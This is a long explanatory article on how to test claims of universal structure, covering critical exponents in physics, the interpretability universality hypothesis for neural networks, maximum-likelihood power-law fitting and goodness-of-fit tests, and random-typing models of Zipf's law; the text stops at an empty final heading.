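# How to test claims of universal mathematical structure inside neural networks

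## What it means to call a structure universal

In physics, universality means that very different materials follow the same mathematical law, with the same exponents, near certain phase transitions. Complex-systems researchers have since applied the term to power laws, in which the probability of a value x falls as x to the power of minus alpha, and to scale-free networks, in which the number of links per node follows a power law. Researchers in interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, now apply it to the networks' weights, geometry and algorithms. In all these fields, calling a mathematical structure universal means claiming that many separately produced systems share it, whatever their details.

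In physics, universality has a theory that explains why different systems share a structure and predicts the numerical values they share. Claims that borrow the idea usually lack such a theory, so they depend much more on how researchers measure the shared structure and what they compare it with.

### A neural network in miniature

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Training sets numbers called weights, which then stay fixed, and the network uses them to compute new numbers, called activations, for each input. A typical neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

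*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one such neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron detects cars, and it responds to car windows in the upper part of the image region it covers and to wheels in the lower part. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the car neuron adds the activations of a wheel neuron and a window neuron, each with a weight of 1, then subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. A photograph of a car with a wheel activation of 0.9 and a window activation of 0.8 gives an output of 0.7. A bicycle, with activations of 0.9 and 0, gives a total of −0.1, so the output is zero.

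The pair (0.9, 0.8) is the layer's representation of the photograph, meaning the list of activations that the network computes for that input. A feature is a property of the input that the activations track, such as the presence of wheels. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions in the space of activations, so a feature can be a single neuron or a weighted mix of several. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In this example, the circuit consists of the wheel, window and car features and the two weights between them. In real networks, a single neuron can track several properties. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

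A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training begins. The training procedure does not fix in advance which neuron will detect wheels, for example, so two networks trained from different seeds may use different neurons to do it. "The same structure" therefore cannot simply mean the same values in the same positions.

### Universality in physics

In the nineteenth century, Andrews found a pressure and temperature at which liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide become indistinguishable. Thirty years later, Pierre Curie studied how iron loses its magnetism when heated and noticed that this resembled the transition in carbon dioxide, as Pelissetto and Vicari (2002) recount in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*. Just below each system's critical temperature Tc, the magnetisation of certain magnets and the density difference between a liquid and its vapour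 both vanish in proportion to (Tc − T)^β, with the same β. Physicists call β a critical exponent.

For this family of materials, Pelissetto and Vicari put the theoretical value at 0.3265, with an error of 0.0003. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two measurements on liquids and vapours, 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002. The first is consistent with the theoretical value, but the second differs from it by about seven times its stated error. Agreement in this field is therefore judged across many experiments. After reviewing dozens, Pelissetto and Vicari concluded that the experiments substantially agree with one another and with theory, with some small discrepancies.

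Many other quantities differ between materials. Cyclohexane and aniline separate below 30.9 °C, and other pairs of liquids separate at other temperatures. According to *Field Theory, Critical Phenomena and Interfaces*, the constants in front of the power laws also vary considerably between mixtures, while the exponents agree within a few percent.

The standard model of the whole family is the Ising model, a lattice on which every site carries a spin of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins tend to align. If +1 stands for "occupied by a molecule" and −1 for "empty", the same model crudely describes a gas. Its exponents depend on the dimension of space, the symmetry of the system and the range of the interactions, not on whether the forces are magnetic or electric. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) describes a test in which Back and colleagues deposited a single atomic layer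 of iron on tungsten and measured β. They found 0.13 ± 0.02, which agrees with the exact theoretical value of 1/8 (0.125) in two dimensions.

As late as 1970, eminent physicists doubted that any sound argument lay behind such regularities; Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, reprints C. N. Yang's objection at a conference in Kyiv. Kenneth Wilson supplied the argument a year later with the renormalisation group. Each step of his method groups neighbouring spins into blocks b sites wide, replaces each block with one averaged spin, and shrinks the lattice so that the blocks sit where the sites used to be. This gives another lattice model with altered interaction strengths, and the step can be repeated. Most of the details that distinguish one material from another fade with each round. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this "a sort of focusing", in which many starting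 models end at one fixed point, a model that the step leaves unchanged. The exponents depend only on how the step acts close to that fixed point. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) explains that all the models that flow there must therefore have the same exponents, and that physicists can calculate them.

The reasoning for one exponent is short. Let t be the relative distance from the critical temperature, and let ξ be the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another. One round of blurring divides every length by b and multiplies t by b^y, where y is a property of the fixed point. So ξ(t) = b ξ(b^y t). Choosing b so that b^y t equals 1 gives

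ξ(t) = t^(−1/y) ξ(1),

a power law with exponent ν = 1/y. Simulations that Pelissetto and Vicari summarise put y at 1.588 for three-dimensional Ising systems, which makes ν about 0.630. The details of the material survive only in the constant ξ(1), and that is why the constants differ while the exponent does not. Rychkov collects four independent routes to the same number:

| Method | ν | Stated error |
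|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Renormalisation group | 0.6292 | 0.0005 |
| Computer simulation | 0.63002 | 0.00010 |
| Conformal bootstrap (bounds from symmetry and consistency) | 0.62997097 | 0.00000012 |

Some questions remain open even here. Rychkov notes that for the class containing superfluid helium, theory and simulation agree with each other but differ from a very precise experiment in the fourth digit. Pelissetto and Vicari report that physicists long disagreed about ionic fluids but now generally place them in the Ising class, though the right exponents may appear only in an extremely narrow range around the critical point. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, gave the first mathematically rigorous bounds, which place ν between 0.5650 and 0.6897 under explicit assumptions. Physicists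 believe, but have not proved, that only one theory satisfies those assumptions.

### The universality hypothesis in interpretability

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed a counterpart for neural networks, which is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This was the last of three claims they labelled speculative, and they called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between finely and coarsely patterned areas, in four image classifiers. They had also seen a few such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects.

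They also described what better evidence would require. Researchers would have to characterise several features closely, show that those same features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated neurons are not enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs even though they are different features. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features", but if it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

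*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) later made the comparison with physics explicit. It likens the similarities among trained networks to universality near phase transitions, and mentions the renormalisation group and convergent evolution in biology as analogies. It adds that nobody fully knows in which settings networks converge, or how far. The analogy with physics is loose. A physicist can say before the experiment that dimension and symmetry matter and chemistry does not, and can give the exponent to four digits. The 2020 hypothesis did not specify which details matter or predict a number that a measurement could contradict.

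### Four strengths of claim

"These networks share a structure" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does little for the others.

The weakest claim of universality is that networks share a functional form, which still allows them to be very different. For example, the weights of two networks might both follow a power law, one with exponent alpha equal to 2 and the other with alpha equal to 4. A tenfold larger value is then a hundred times rarer in the first network and ten thousand times rarer in the second.

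A stronger claim is that the parameter values match too. Critical exponents in physics are the standard example. A fluid and a magnet can share the exponent β even though different forces act between their atoms, so matching values don't show that the underlying mechanisms are the same.

Claims about representations usually concern geometry up to rotation. In the earlier example, the car photograph at (0.9, 0.8) and the bicycle at (0.9, 0) lie 0.8 apart. A second network that allows negative activations could have one neuron that computes (wheels + windows)/√2 and another that computes (windows − wheels)/√2. It would place the car at roughly (1.20, −0.07) and the bicycle at (0.64, −0.64). These coordinates are all different, but the car and bicycle are still 0.8 apart, and all other distances are also unchanged, because the second network has only rotated the axes by 45 degrees. Researchers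 therefore compare networks with similarity measures, which score how alike two sets of representations of the same inputs are, and most of these measures ignore rotation.

The strongest claim is that the networks share a mechanism, meaning they compute their answers by the same steps. Matching outputs cannot establish this. Simon and colleagues describe image generators of two quite different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This shows that the designs learn nearly the same function, but it does not show how each design computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the point more generally, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the algorithm it uses. On their account, an explanation is unfaithful if it reproduces a network's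 outputs through different intermediate steps.

Recent results on whether models share mechanisms are mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compared language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on the same task. Qwen models had a consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) write the relevant signal. In other families, the information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found that a few hundred features shared by a pair of large vision models were enough to recover 89–98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both. The two papers studied different kinds of model and defined a shared circuit differently, so neither result refutes the other.

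### Across what?

A claim of universality also needs a scope. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats a trained model as the product of an architecture, a set of starting parameters and a training data set, and asks which of these can change while a finding still holds. The narrowest claims cover only a change of random seed, wider ones cover new architectures or training data, and the widest cover different modalities, such as text and images. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is among the widest, since it holds that models converge on one representation as they grow larger.

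Even at the narrowest scope, the answer can be mixed. Trott searched four sizes of Pythia language model, with nine seeds of each, for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). In every size, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing, so whether the seeds "share" these heads depends on which of the two the claim is about. Trott lists five respects in which two circuits can correspond: function, position, development during training, relation to other components, and geometric configuration. He also points out that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head is for.

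### Where a match can come from

Suppose two image classifiers both place photographs of cars close to photographs of lorries. Four explanations are common for findings like this, and more than one can be true at once.

The two networks may match because training led them from different random starts to the same arrangement, either because it helps with the task or because the training procedure favours it. Simon and colleagues cite a proof that the training procedure favours one arrangement in deep linear networks, which are simplified networks that use only multiplication and addition.

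Alternatively, the structure may come from the data. Photographs of cars and lorries have roads and grey metal in common before any network processes them. Many classes of images and sounds also have spectra that follow power laws, so a power law inside a network trained on them may come from the data too. The finding could still be interesting, because Simon and colleagues suggest that research on networks may then be research on the structure of data.

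Architecture alone can give two networks matching structure, without any training. In a very wide layer with random weights, the similarity between two inputs is an average over many random features. By the law of large numbers, this average is nearly the same for every random draw of the weights, so two untrained networks of this kind will match closely.

Finally, the match may be an artifact of the measurement, because the score is high for almost any pair of networks or because it detects one kind of similarity and misses others. Simon and colleagues report Gröger and colleagues' finding that the apparent convergence of large models depends crucially on the similarity measure.

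### Null hypotheses, p-values and likelihood

Researchers use controls to separate these explanations. A null hypothesis is a precise statement of what the data would look like if the claimed structure were absent. Suppose we find the nearest neighbour of each of 20 photographs among the other 19, first in network A and then in network B. If the two networks had nothing in common, the neighbours would match one time in 19, or for about one photograph in the whole set. In this example, they match for 5.

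The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here that means 5 or more matches, which has a probability of about 0.003 if the photographs are treated as independent. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also does not measure how alike the networks are. The neighbours still differ for 15 of the 20 photographs, and with enough photographs even a slight resemblance would produce a tiny p-value.

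The choice of null hypothesis matters more than the size of the p-value. The hypothesis that two networks have nothing in common is very easy to reject when both process the same photographs, and even after it is rejected, the match could still come from the data or the architecture. A pair of untrained networks provides a stricter comparison. If they also match on 5 photographs out of 20, the test is no evidence that training produced the match.

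The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of getting exactly the observed data if that hypothesis is true. If the networks match only by chance, the probability of exactly 5 matches is about 0.003. If they match on a quarter of all photographs, it is about 0.20, which is some 70 times higher. This ratio compares only these two hypotheses, and a third might make the data more probable than either does. The ratio also overstates the evidence for the second hypothesis if the researcher chose "a quarter" after seeing 5 matches out of 20.

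## Testing whether data follow a power law

If a quantity x follows a power law, then ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, so its distribution is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Pareto used this fact to study the distribution of wealth at the end of the nineteenth century, and his method remained the usual one for about a hundred years. Researchers drew a histogram on logarithmic axes, fitted a line to it and read the exponent off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, showed that this method can give badly wrong results and assembled a replacement from existing statistical techniques. The replacement tests only the weakest claim of universality, that systems share a functional form, and many reported power laws do not clearly pass it.

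### Straight lines from other distributions

Clauset and colleagues drew 100 random numbers from each of three distributions with a minimum of 15: a power law with exponent 2.5, an exponential and a log-normal. In an exponential distribution, every fixed increase in x cuts the probability by the same factor, so very large values hardly ever occur. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of x follows a bell curve. On log-log axes, all three samples look roughly straight, and a reader could easily mistake them for power laws with different exponents.

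This is partly because the data cover a short range. The largest of 100 draws from this exponential distribution is typically about 55, less than four times the minimum, and few curves bend visibly over so short a range. Draws from the log-normal distribution cover a much wider range, but its curve bends slowly. Its slope on these axes is −1.6 at x = 15 and −2.2 at x = 150, and only about 8 of the 100 points lie beyond 150, too few to make the change in slope visible. A high r², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, is little evidence of a power law, though researchers often cited it as a sign of a good fit. For data of this sort, r² is usually high whatever the true distribution.

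A fitted line can also give the wrong exponent when the data do follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a continuous power law with exponent 2.5 and tried several methods of recovering the exponent. Some use the cumulative distribution, the share of values at or above x.

| Method | Estimated exponent | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 1.39 | 0.05 |
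| Line through a histogram with bins that widen as x grows | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Line through the cumulative distribution, equal bins | 2.480 | 0.004 |
| Line through the cumulative distribution, no bins | 2.4869 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

The stated errors are far too small. Even the fourth estimate, which is close to the true value, misses it by more than forty times its stated error. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, ran a similar test on whole numbers, again with a true exponent of 2.5. Over 50 runs, fitting lines to the two kinds of histogram gave average exponents of 1.59 and 1.78, while maximum likelihood gave an average of 2.50. Much of the bias comes from the tail, where many bins contain one observation or none. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, found that giving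 fuller bins more weight did not remove it.

### Estimating the exponent

The method of maximum likelihood picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the model starts at a lower bound x_min, and for now we can assume that we know it. Above x_min the probability density is

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) (x/x_min)^(−α).

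The logarithm of the likelihood of n independent values is the sum of their log densities:

L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to α is zero, so n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(x_i/x_min). Solving for α gives the estimate and, from the width of the peak, its approximate standard error:

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),  σ = (α̂ − 1)/√n.

For the five values 10, 12, 15, 25 and 60, with x_min = 10, the ratios to x_min are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 6. Their natural logarithms are 0, 0.182, 0.405, 0.916 and 1.792, which add up to 3.296. The estimated exponent is therefore 1 + 5/3.296, or about 2.52, and its standard error is 1.52/√5, or about 0.68.

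The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if we drew repeated samples of five from the same power law. For a sample this small, the simple formula's value of 0.68 is too low. Clauset and colleagues' exact results for a fixed x_min show that if the true exponent were 2.52, estimates from samples of five would average 2.90 with a standard deviation of 1.09. An exact 95% confidence interval for the five values runs from about 1.5 to 4.1. With an exponent of 1.5, a tenfold larger value is about 30 times rarer, and with an exponent of 4.1 it is about 13,000 times rarer, so these data hardly constrain the tail. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so reducing it from 0.68 to 0.068 takes 500 values.

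Estimating the exponent for whole-number data, such as counts of citations or links, requires a different formula, which usually has to be solved by computer. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to whole numbers with a true exponent of 2.5 and x_min = 1, they got an estimate of 4.46. Replacing x_min with x_min − ½ inside the continuous formula's logarithm gives an estimate accurate to about 1% when x_min is at least 6.

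The formula returns an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the data enter the likelihood only through their geometric mean, so any two samples of the same size with the same geometric mean give the same exponent. Five copies of 19.33 have the same geometric mean as the five values above, so they also give an exponent of 2.52 and a standard error of 0.68, even though five identical values look nothing like a power law.

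### Choosing where the tail begins

Setting x_min too low biases the exponent by including values that do not follow the power law, while setting it too high discards good data. Maximum likelihood cannot be used to choose x_min, because changing x_min changes which data the likelihood covers. Virkar and Clauset note that for binned data, maximizing the likelihood over x_min would always result in the last bin.

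Clauset and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead. For each candidate x_min they discard the smaller values, fit the exponent to the rest and calculate

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|,

where S(x) is the share of the remaining data at or above x, and P(x) = (x/x_min)^(1 − α̂) is the share that the fitted power law predicts. They keep the x_min with the smallest D. In the example, two of the five values are at least 25, so S(25) is 0.40. The fitted law predicts 2.5^(−1.52), or 0.25, which leaves a gap of 0.15. The largest gap is 0.20 and lies just above 10, where the fitted law puts all its probability but only four of the five values lie. For the five copies of 19.33, D is 0.63, because the fitted law puts 63% of its probability below 19.33 and the sample has nothing there.

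In tests on artificial data, this rule recovered the true x_min well when about 1,000 or more observations lay in the tail. However, *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for these methods, notes that D is insensitive to differences in the extreme tail, where most of a power law's interesting behaviour occurs. The Anderson–Darling distance gives the tail more weight, but Clauset and colleagues found that it set x_min at least ten times too high. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) analysed the original rule mathematically and, according to the review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), found that it tends to choose a higher x_min than is optimal, which makes the estimated exponent less accurate.

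### Testing the fit by simulation

Even a sample from a true power law never matches the curve exactly, so the next step is to find out how large a mismatch chance alone produces. Clauset and colleagues do this by simulation:

1. Fit the power law to the real data and record D.
2. Generate an artificial data set of the same size. Above x_min, draw values from the fitted power law. Below x_min, draw them at random from the real data, keeping the same expected proportion of values in the tail.
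3. Fit the artificial data set from scratch, with its own x_min and exponent, and record its D.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real one.

About 2,500 repetitions make the p-value accurate to within about 0.01. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or lower. *Self-similarity of mobility networks* (2026) uses a similar simulated test with the same threshold.

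The fresh fit in step 3 is essential because the standard tables for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test apply only to a curve chosen without using the data. A curve fitted to the data lies closer to them, so with the standard tables the test rejects too rarely, as Goldstein and colleagues explain.

The null hypothesis here is the power law itself, so a small p-value is evidence against the claim of a power law, whereas in the example with 20 photographs a small p-value supported the claim of shared structure. A large p-value means only that the data do not rule it out. The five values from 10 to 60 pass the test easily, because samples of five from a true power law often lie more than 0.20 from their fitted curves, but five copies of 19.33 fail.

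### Comparing the power law with rivals

A power law that passes may still fit no better than some other distribution. The likelihood-ratio test compares two candidates, each fitted to the same data above the same x_min, by adding up the differences between their log densities:

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)].

If p₁ is the power law, a positive R favours it and a negative R favours the rival. When R is close to zero, chance can easily determine its sign, so the test also needs the standard deviation σ of the individual terms. For large n, Vuong's method compares R/(σ√n) with a standard normal distribution. This gives the probability of getting an R at least this far from zero if neither distribution were truly closer to the data.

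For the five values, the best-fitting exponential distribution starting at 10 has a mean of 24.4. R is 0.61, so the data are about 1.8 times as probable under the power law as under the exponential. But the five terms range from −0.48 to 0.78, R/(σ√n) is only 0.59, and the p-value is about 0.55. The p-value is only a rough guide for so small a sample, but it leaves the test undecided. A small p-value in this test means that the sign of R is reliable, though both distributions may still fit poorly.

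A common alternative, the power law with an exponential cut-off, x^(−α) e^(−λx), requires a modified version of the test. This distribution follows a power law at first and then falls faster. It includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0, so it can never fit worse. The modified test therefore checks whether the fit improves by more than the extra parameter would produce by chance.

Clauset and colleagues tested the method on artificial power-law and log-normal data. When they used only the sign of R, they often chose the wrong distribution at moderate sample sizes. When they also required a p-value below 0.05, they chose wrongly in only a few cases per thousand, and they treated the doubtful cases as undecided.

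### Twenty-four data sets

They then applied the whole recipe to 24 real data sets that researchers had at some time believed to follow power laws. In 17 of them the simulated test did not reject the power law. In the other seven it did: the sizes of web downloads, earthquakes, links to web sites, forest fires, personal wealth, visits to web sites, and the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*. Eight of the 24 show the range of outcomes, with the overall support for the power law as Clauset and colleagues judged it:

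| Data set | Values in the tail | Exponent | p-value | Support for the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 1.95 | 0.49 | good |
| Populations of US cities | 580 | 2.37 | 0.76 | moderate |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 | 2.4 | 0.68 | moderate |
| Solar flares | 1,711 | 1.79 | 1.00 | only with a cut-off |
| Telephone calls received | 102,592 | 2.09 | 0.63 | only with a cut-off |
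| Earthquakes in California | 11,697 | 1.64 | 0.00 | only with a cut-off |
| Links to web sites | 28,986 | 2.34 | 0.00 | only with a cut-off |
| Wealth of the richest Americans | 302 | 2.3 | 0.00 | none |

"Moderate" means that the power law fits but so do other distributions. Only the word counts were rated "good", and even they fit a power law only slightly better than a log-normal distribution, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.69). The comparisons ruled out the log-normal for just one of the 24 data sets, the web downloads, where the power law had also failed. A high p-value is not enough to establish a power law. The solar flares had the highest possible p-value in the simulated test, but a power law with a cut-off fits them clearly better.

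In 2012 Stumpf and Porter wrote in *Science* that many reported power laws had been tested statistically and the "overwhelming majority" had failed. The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Power Laws* quotes the passage, which cites Clauset and colleagues as evidence. The statement is wrong if failing means that the test rejects the power law, because 17 of the 24 power laws that Clauset and colleagues tested passed. It is closer to the truth if a power law must also fit better than every rival distribution, though most of those comparisons were inconclusive.

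The exponents give little support to the stronger universality claim that different data sets share the same exponent. Among the 17 data sets that passed, they range from 1.7 for the intensity of wars to 4.3 for the number of papers per mathematician. Some also differ from earlier published estimates for the same data. For citations to scientific papers, the earlier estimates were 2.9 and 2.5, whereas maximum likelihood gives 3.16 ± 0.06.

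*Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) later applied the recipe to a larger set of citation data, covering 2.2 million articles in 27 fields. It rejected the power law in 13 fields, including medicine, computer science and economics. In the other 14, the exponents ranged from 3.24 to 4.69, and the likelihood-ratio test usually could not distinguish the power law from alternative distributions. The power law usually covered less than 1% of the papers in a field. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) applied similar methods to 927 network data sets. The same questions arise about power laws in the weights of trained neural networks.

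### The effect of sample size

With little data, the test can rarely reject a power law, even when the data follow another distribution. When Clauset and colleagues repeated it on samples of up to 100 from their three artificial distributions, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 for the exponential and the log-normal as well as for the true power law. Of the 24 real data sets, four have fewer than 100 values in the tail, including religious denominations (39) and electrical blackouts (59), and the power law passed in all four. Only values above x_min enter the fit, so a large data set can still provide a weak test. The census listed 19,447 US cities, towns and villages, but only 580 were above the cutoff of about 52,000 inhabitants.

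With a great deal of data, the problem is the reverse, and the test can reject a distribution that is very close to a power law. Goldstein and colleagues tabulated the largest difference in cumulative probability between samples from true power laws and the curves fitted to them. For nine samples in ten, this difference is within 0.058 when there are 100 values and within 0.0059 when there are 10,000. Suppose a real distribution differs from the nearest power law by at most 0.02, which would be invisible on most plots. A sample of 100 from this distribution will usually pass the test, but a sample of 10,000 will almost always fail. Large samples can still pass, as the telephone call data did with more than 100,000 values in the tail.

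Small differences in coverage can matter too. For all sciences combined, Brzezinski obtained a p-value of 0.076, just below the threshold, with one citation database. The p-value was 0.85 in earlier work on a corresponding set of papers from another database.

### Dependent and pooled observations

The likelihood formulas multiply the probabilities of the individual values, which is correct only if the values are independent. In complex systems they seldom are. For example, a large earthquake sets off others, and grammar restricts which words can follow one another. If a test rejects the power law, the distribution could therefore be something else, or the observations could merely depend on one another.

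Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, demonstrated the problem with an artificial sequence that follows a power law by construction. At each step, their procedure usually proposes a number close to the previous one, but once in a hundred steps it proposes a fresh draw from the power law. A rule for accepting or rejecting these proposals ensures that the long-run frequencies match the power law exactly. Over short stretches, the values tend to be similar, so their frequencies deviate from the power law more than those of independent draws would. The standard test assumes independent draws, and in long sequences it rejected the true power law almost every time.

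To correct for this, they estimate how far apart in the sequence two observations must be to be effectively independent. They then shuffle the data and keep only as many values as there are independent observations. In the artificial sequence the gap was 407, so 100,000 values carried about as much information as 245 independent ones. With samples of that size, the test rejected the true power law in 5% of cases, the expected rate at their threshold of 0.05.

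The correction changed the result for some real data. Gerlach and Altmann tested the Gutenberg–Richter law, which amounts to a power law for the strength of earthquakes, on 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California. The standard test rejected the law. But they estimated that earthquakes in this sequence become independent only when they are 791 events, or about five months, apart, and the corrected test did not reject the law. It would do so only if the true gap were below about 100 events, or 20 days. The result for word frequencies in *Ulysses* was uncertain. The corrected test still rejected a power law for the numbers of links in a network of Internet systems.

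For the earthquakes, the correction divides the sample size of 59,555 by 791. This leaves about 75 independent observations, which are too few to rule out much. Gerlach and Altmann stress that failing to reject a law never confirms it. Their result removes a piece of evidence against the Gutenberg–Richter law but adds little in its favour.

The test also assumes that all the values come from one distribution, and pooling data can break this assumption in a way that favours the power law. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) examined the distances that 1,537 people travelled. Tests of each person's longest trips rejected the power law for 52.9% of people, but tests of same-sized samples from everyone's trips combined rejected it only 16.7% of the time. Sample size cannot explain the difference, and a check for repeated commutes gave a similar result. The power law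 described the population much better than it described individuals, so a claim that many systems share a power law needs a separate test of each system.

### When an approximate law is enough

Some researchers object to simply accepting or rejecting such laws. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) quotes the economists Gabaix and Ioannides, who study city sizes and would rather ask how well a law fits: "With an infinitely large data set, one can reject any non-tautological theory." The monograph agrees and recommends comparing the law with equally simple alternatives, on the grounds that dependence between observations should affect all the candidates similarly. That is reasonable but not guaranteed, and Gerlach and Altmann expect dependence to make the choice between models less certain too.

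Clauset and colleagues accept part of the objection. A network engineer estimating how often very large files will arrive may need to know only that the distribution has a heavy tail. The exact form matters more to someone who wants to infer the process that produced the data, because different processes lead to different distributions.

The choice of distribution also matters for predictions beyond the range of the data. The likelihood-ratio test could not distinguish between a power law and an exponential distribution for the five values from 10 to 60. But the fitted power law predicts that about one value in 500 exceeds 600, while the fitted exponential predicts fewer than one in 10^17.

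## Zipf's law and the many processes that produce it

In its simplest form, Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word in a text occurs 12,000 times, the second should occur about 6,000 times and the third about 4,000. The law is named after George Kingsley Zipf, who studied it in the 1920s, but *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* names the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup as perhaps the first to notice the pattern. Of the 24 power laws that Clauset and colleagues tested, the one for word counts in *Moby Dick* had the best support, but researchers still disagree about why word frequencies follow this pattern.

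This is a power law in the sense of the previous section. If a word has rank r, then r words, including itself, are at least as frequent, so the number of words with frequency x or more is proportional to 1/x. The corresponding distribution p(x) has an exponent of 2, and the measured exponent for *Moby Dick* is 1.95.

### Random typing

*Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* (Miller, 1957) showed that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would produce words whose frequencies nearly follow Zipf's law. In a simple version, the keyboard has three keys, a, b and the space bar, and the monkey presses each with probability 1/3. Every unbroken string of letters counts as a word, and extra spaces are ignored.

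| Word length | Possible words | Ranks | Frequency of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3–6 | 1/18 |
| 3 | 8 | 7–14 | 1/54 |
| 4 | 16 | 15–30 | 1/162 |

Each extra letter doubles the number of possible words, which roughly doubles the ranks, and makes any particular word three times rarer. Frequency therefore falls as rank to the power −ln 3/ln 2, or about −1.58. The number of words and the frequency of each word both change exponentially with length, so they are related by a power law.

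With m equally likely letters and a space bar that the monkey hits with probability q, frequency falls as rank to the power −s, where

s = 1 − ln(1 − q)/ln m.

The exponent of p(x) is 1 + 1/s. As Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, it is close to 2 when the alphabet is reasonably large and spaces are fairly rare. With 26 letters and one keystroke in five a space, s is 1.07 and the exponent is 1.94, almost exactly the value for *Moby Dick*.

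Zipf argued that frequent words are short because speakers save effort. Random typing also makes frequent words short, and according to *Modelling Zipfian Distributions in Language*, Miller thought this invalidated Zipf's explanation. The random-typing monkey is still a standard null model, and *Miller's monkey updated* revisits it in the continuing debate over whether language is designed for efficient communication.

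### Comparing random text with real text

If people wrote by choosing letters at random, the number of distinct words would grow exponentially with word length. Newman plotted the word lengths in *Moby Dick* and found no such growth, since there are hardly any very long words.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, asked whether random typing reproduces the ranks and frequencies of real words. They took ten English texts, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, and generated random texts with the same number of words. In the simplest version, all characters were equally likely. Another used the real text's probability of a space, and the most realistic used its probability of every character. They compared the real and random texts on the number of distinct words, the mean rank and the standard deviation of the ranks.

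The real and random texts differed in every comparison, and the closest real value was 36.8 standard deviations from the random average. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* has 2,574 distinct words, and random texts with the same character frequencies had far more, by 147 standard deviations. The misfit is also visible on a graph, so it is not merely a product of large samples. When all letters are equally likely, random text produces a stepped curve because all words of the same length have the same probability, as in the table above. Unequal letter probabilities smooth the steps but don't remove the misfit.

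Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg acknowledge that random typing might fit better with settings they did not try. They also suggest that Zipf's law might be a fundamental law of language, but their test can't support this because rejecting random typing rules out only one of the other explanations.

### Three other mechanisms

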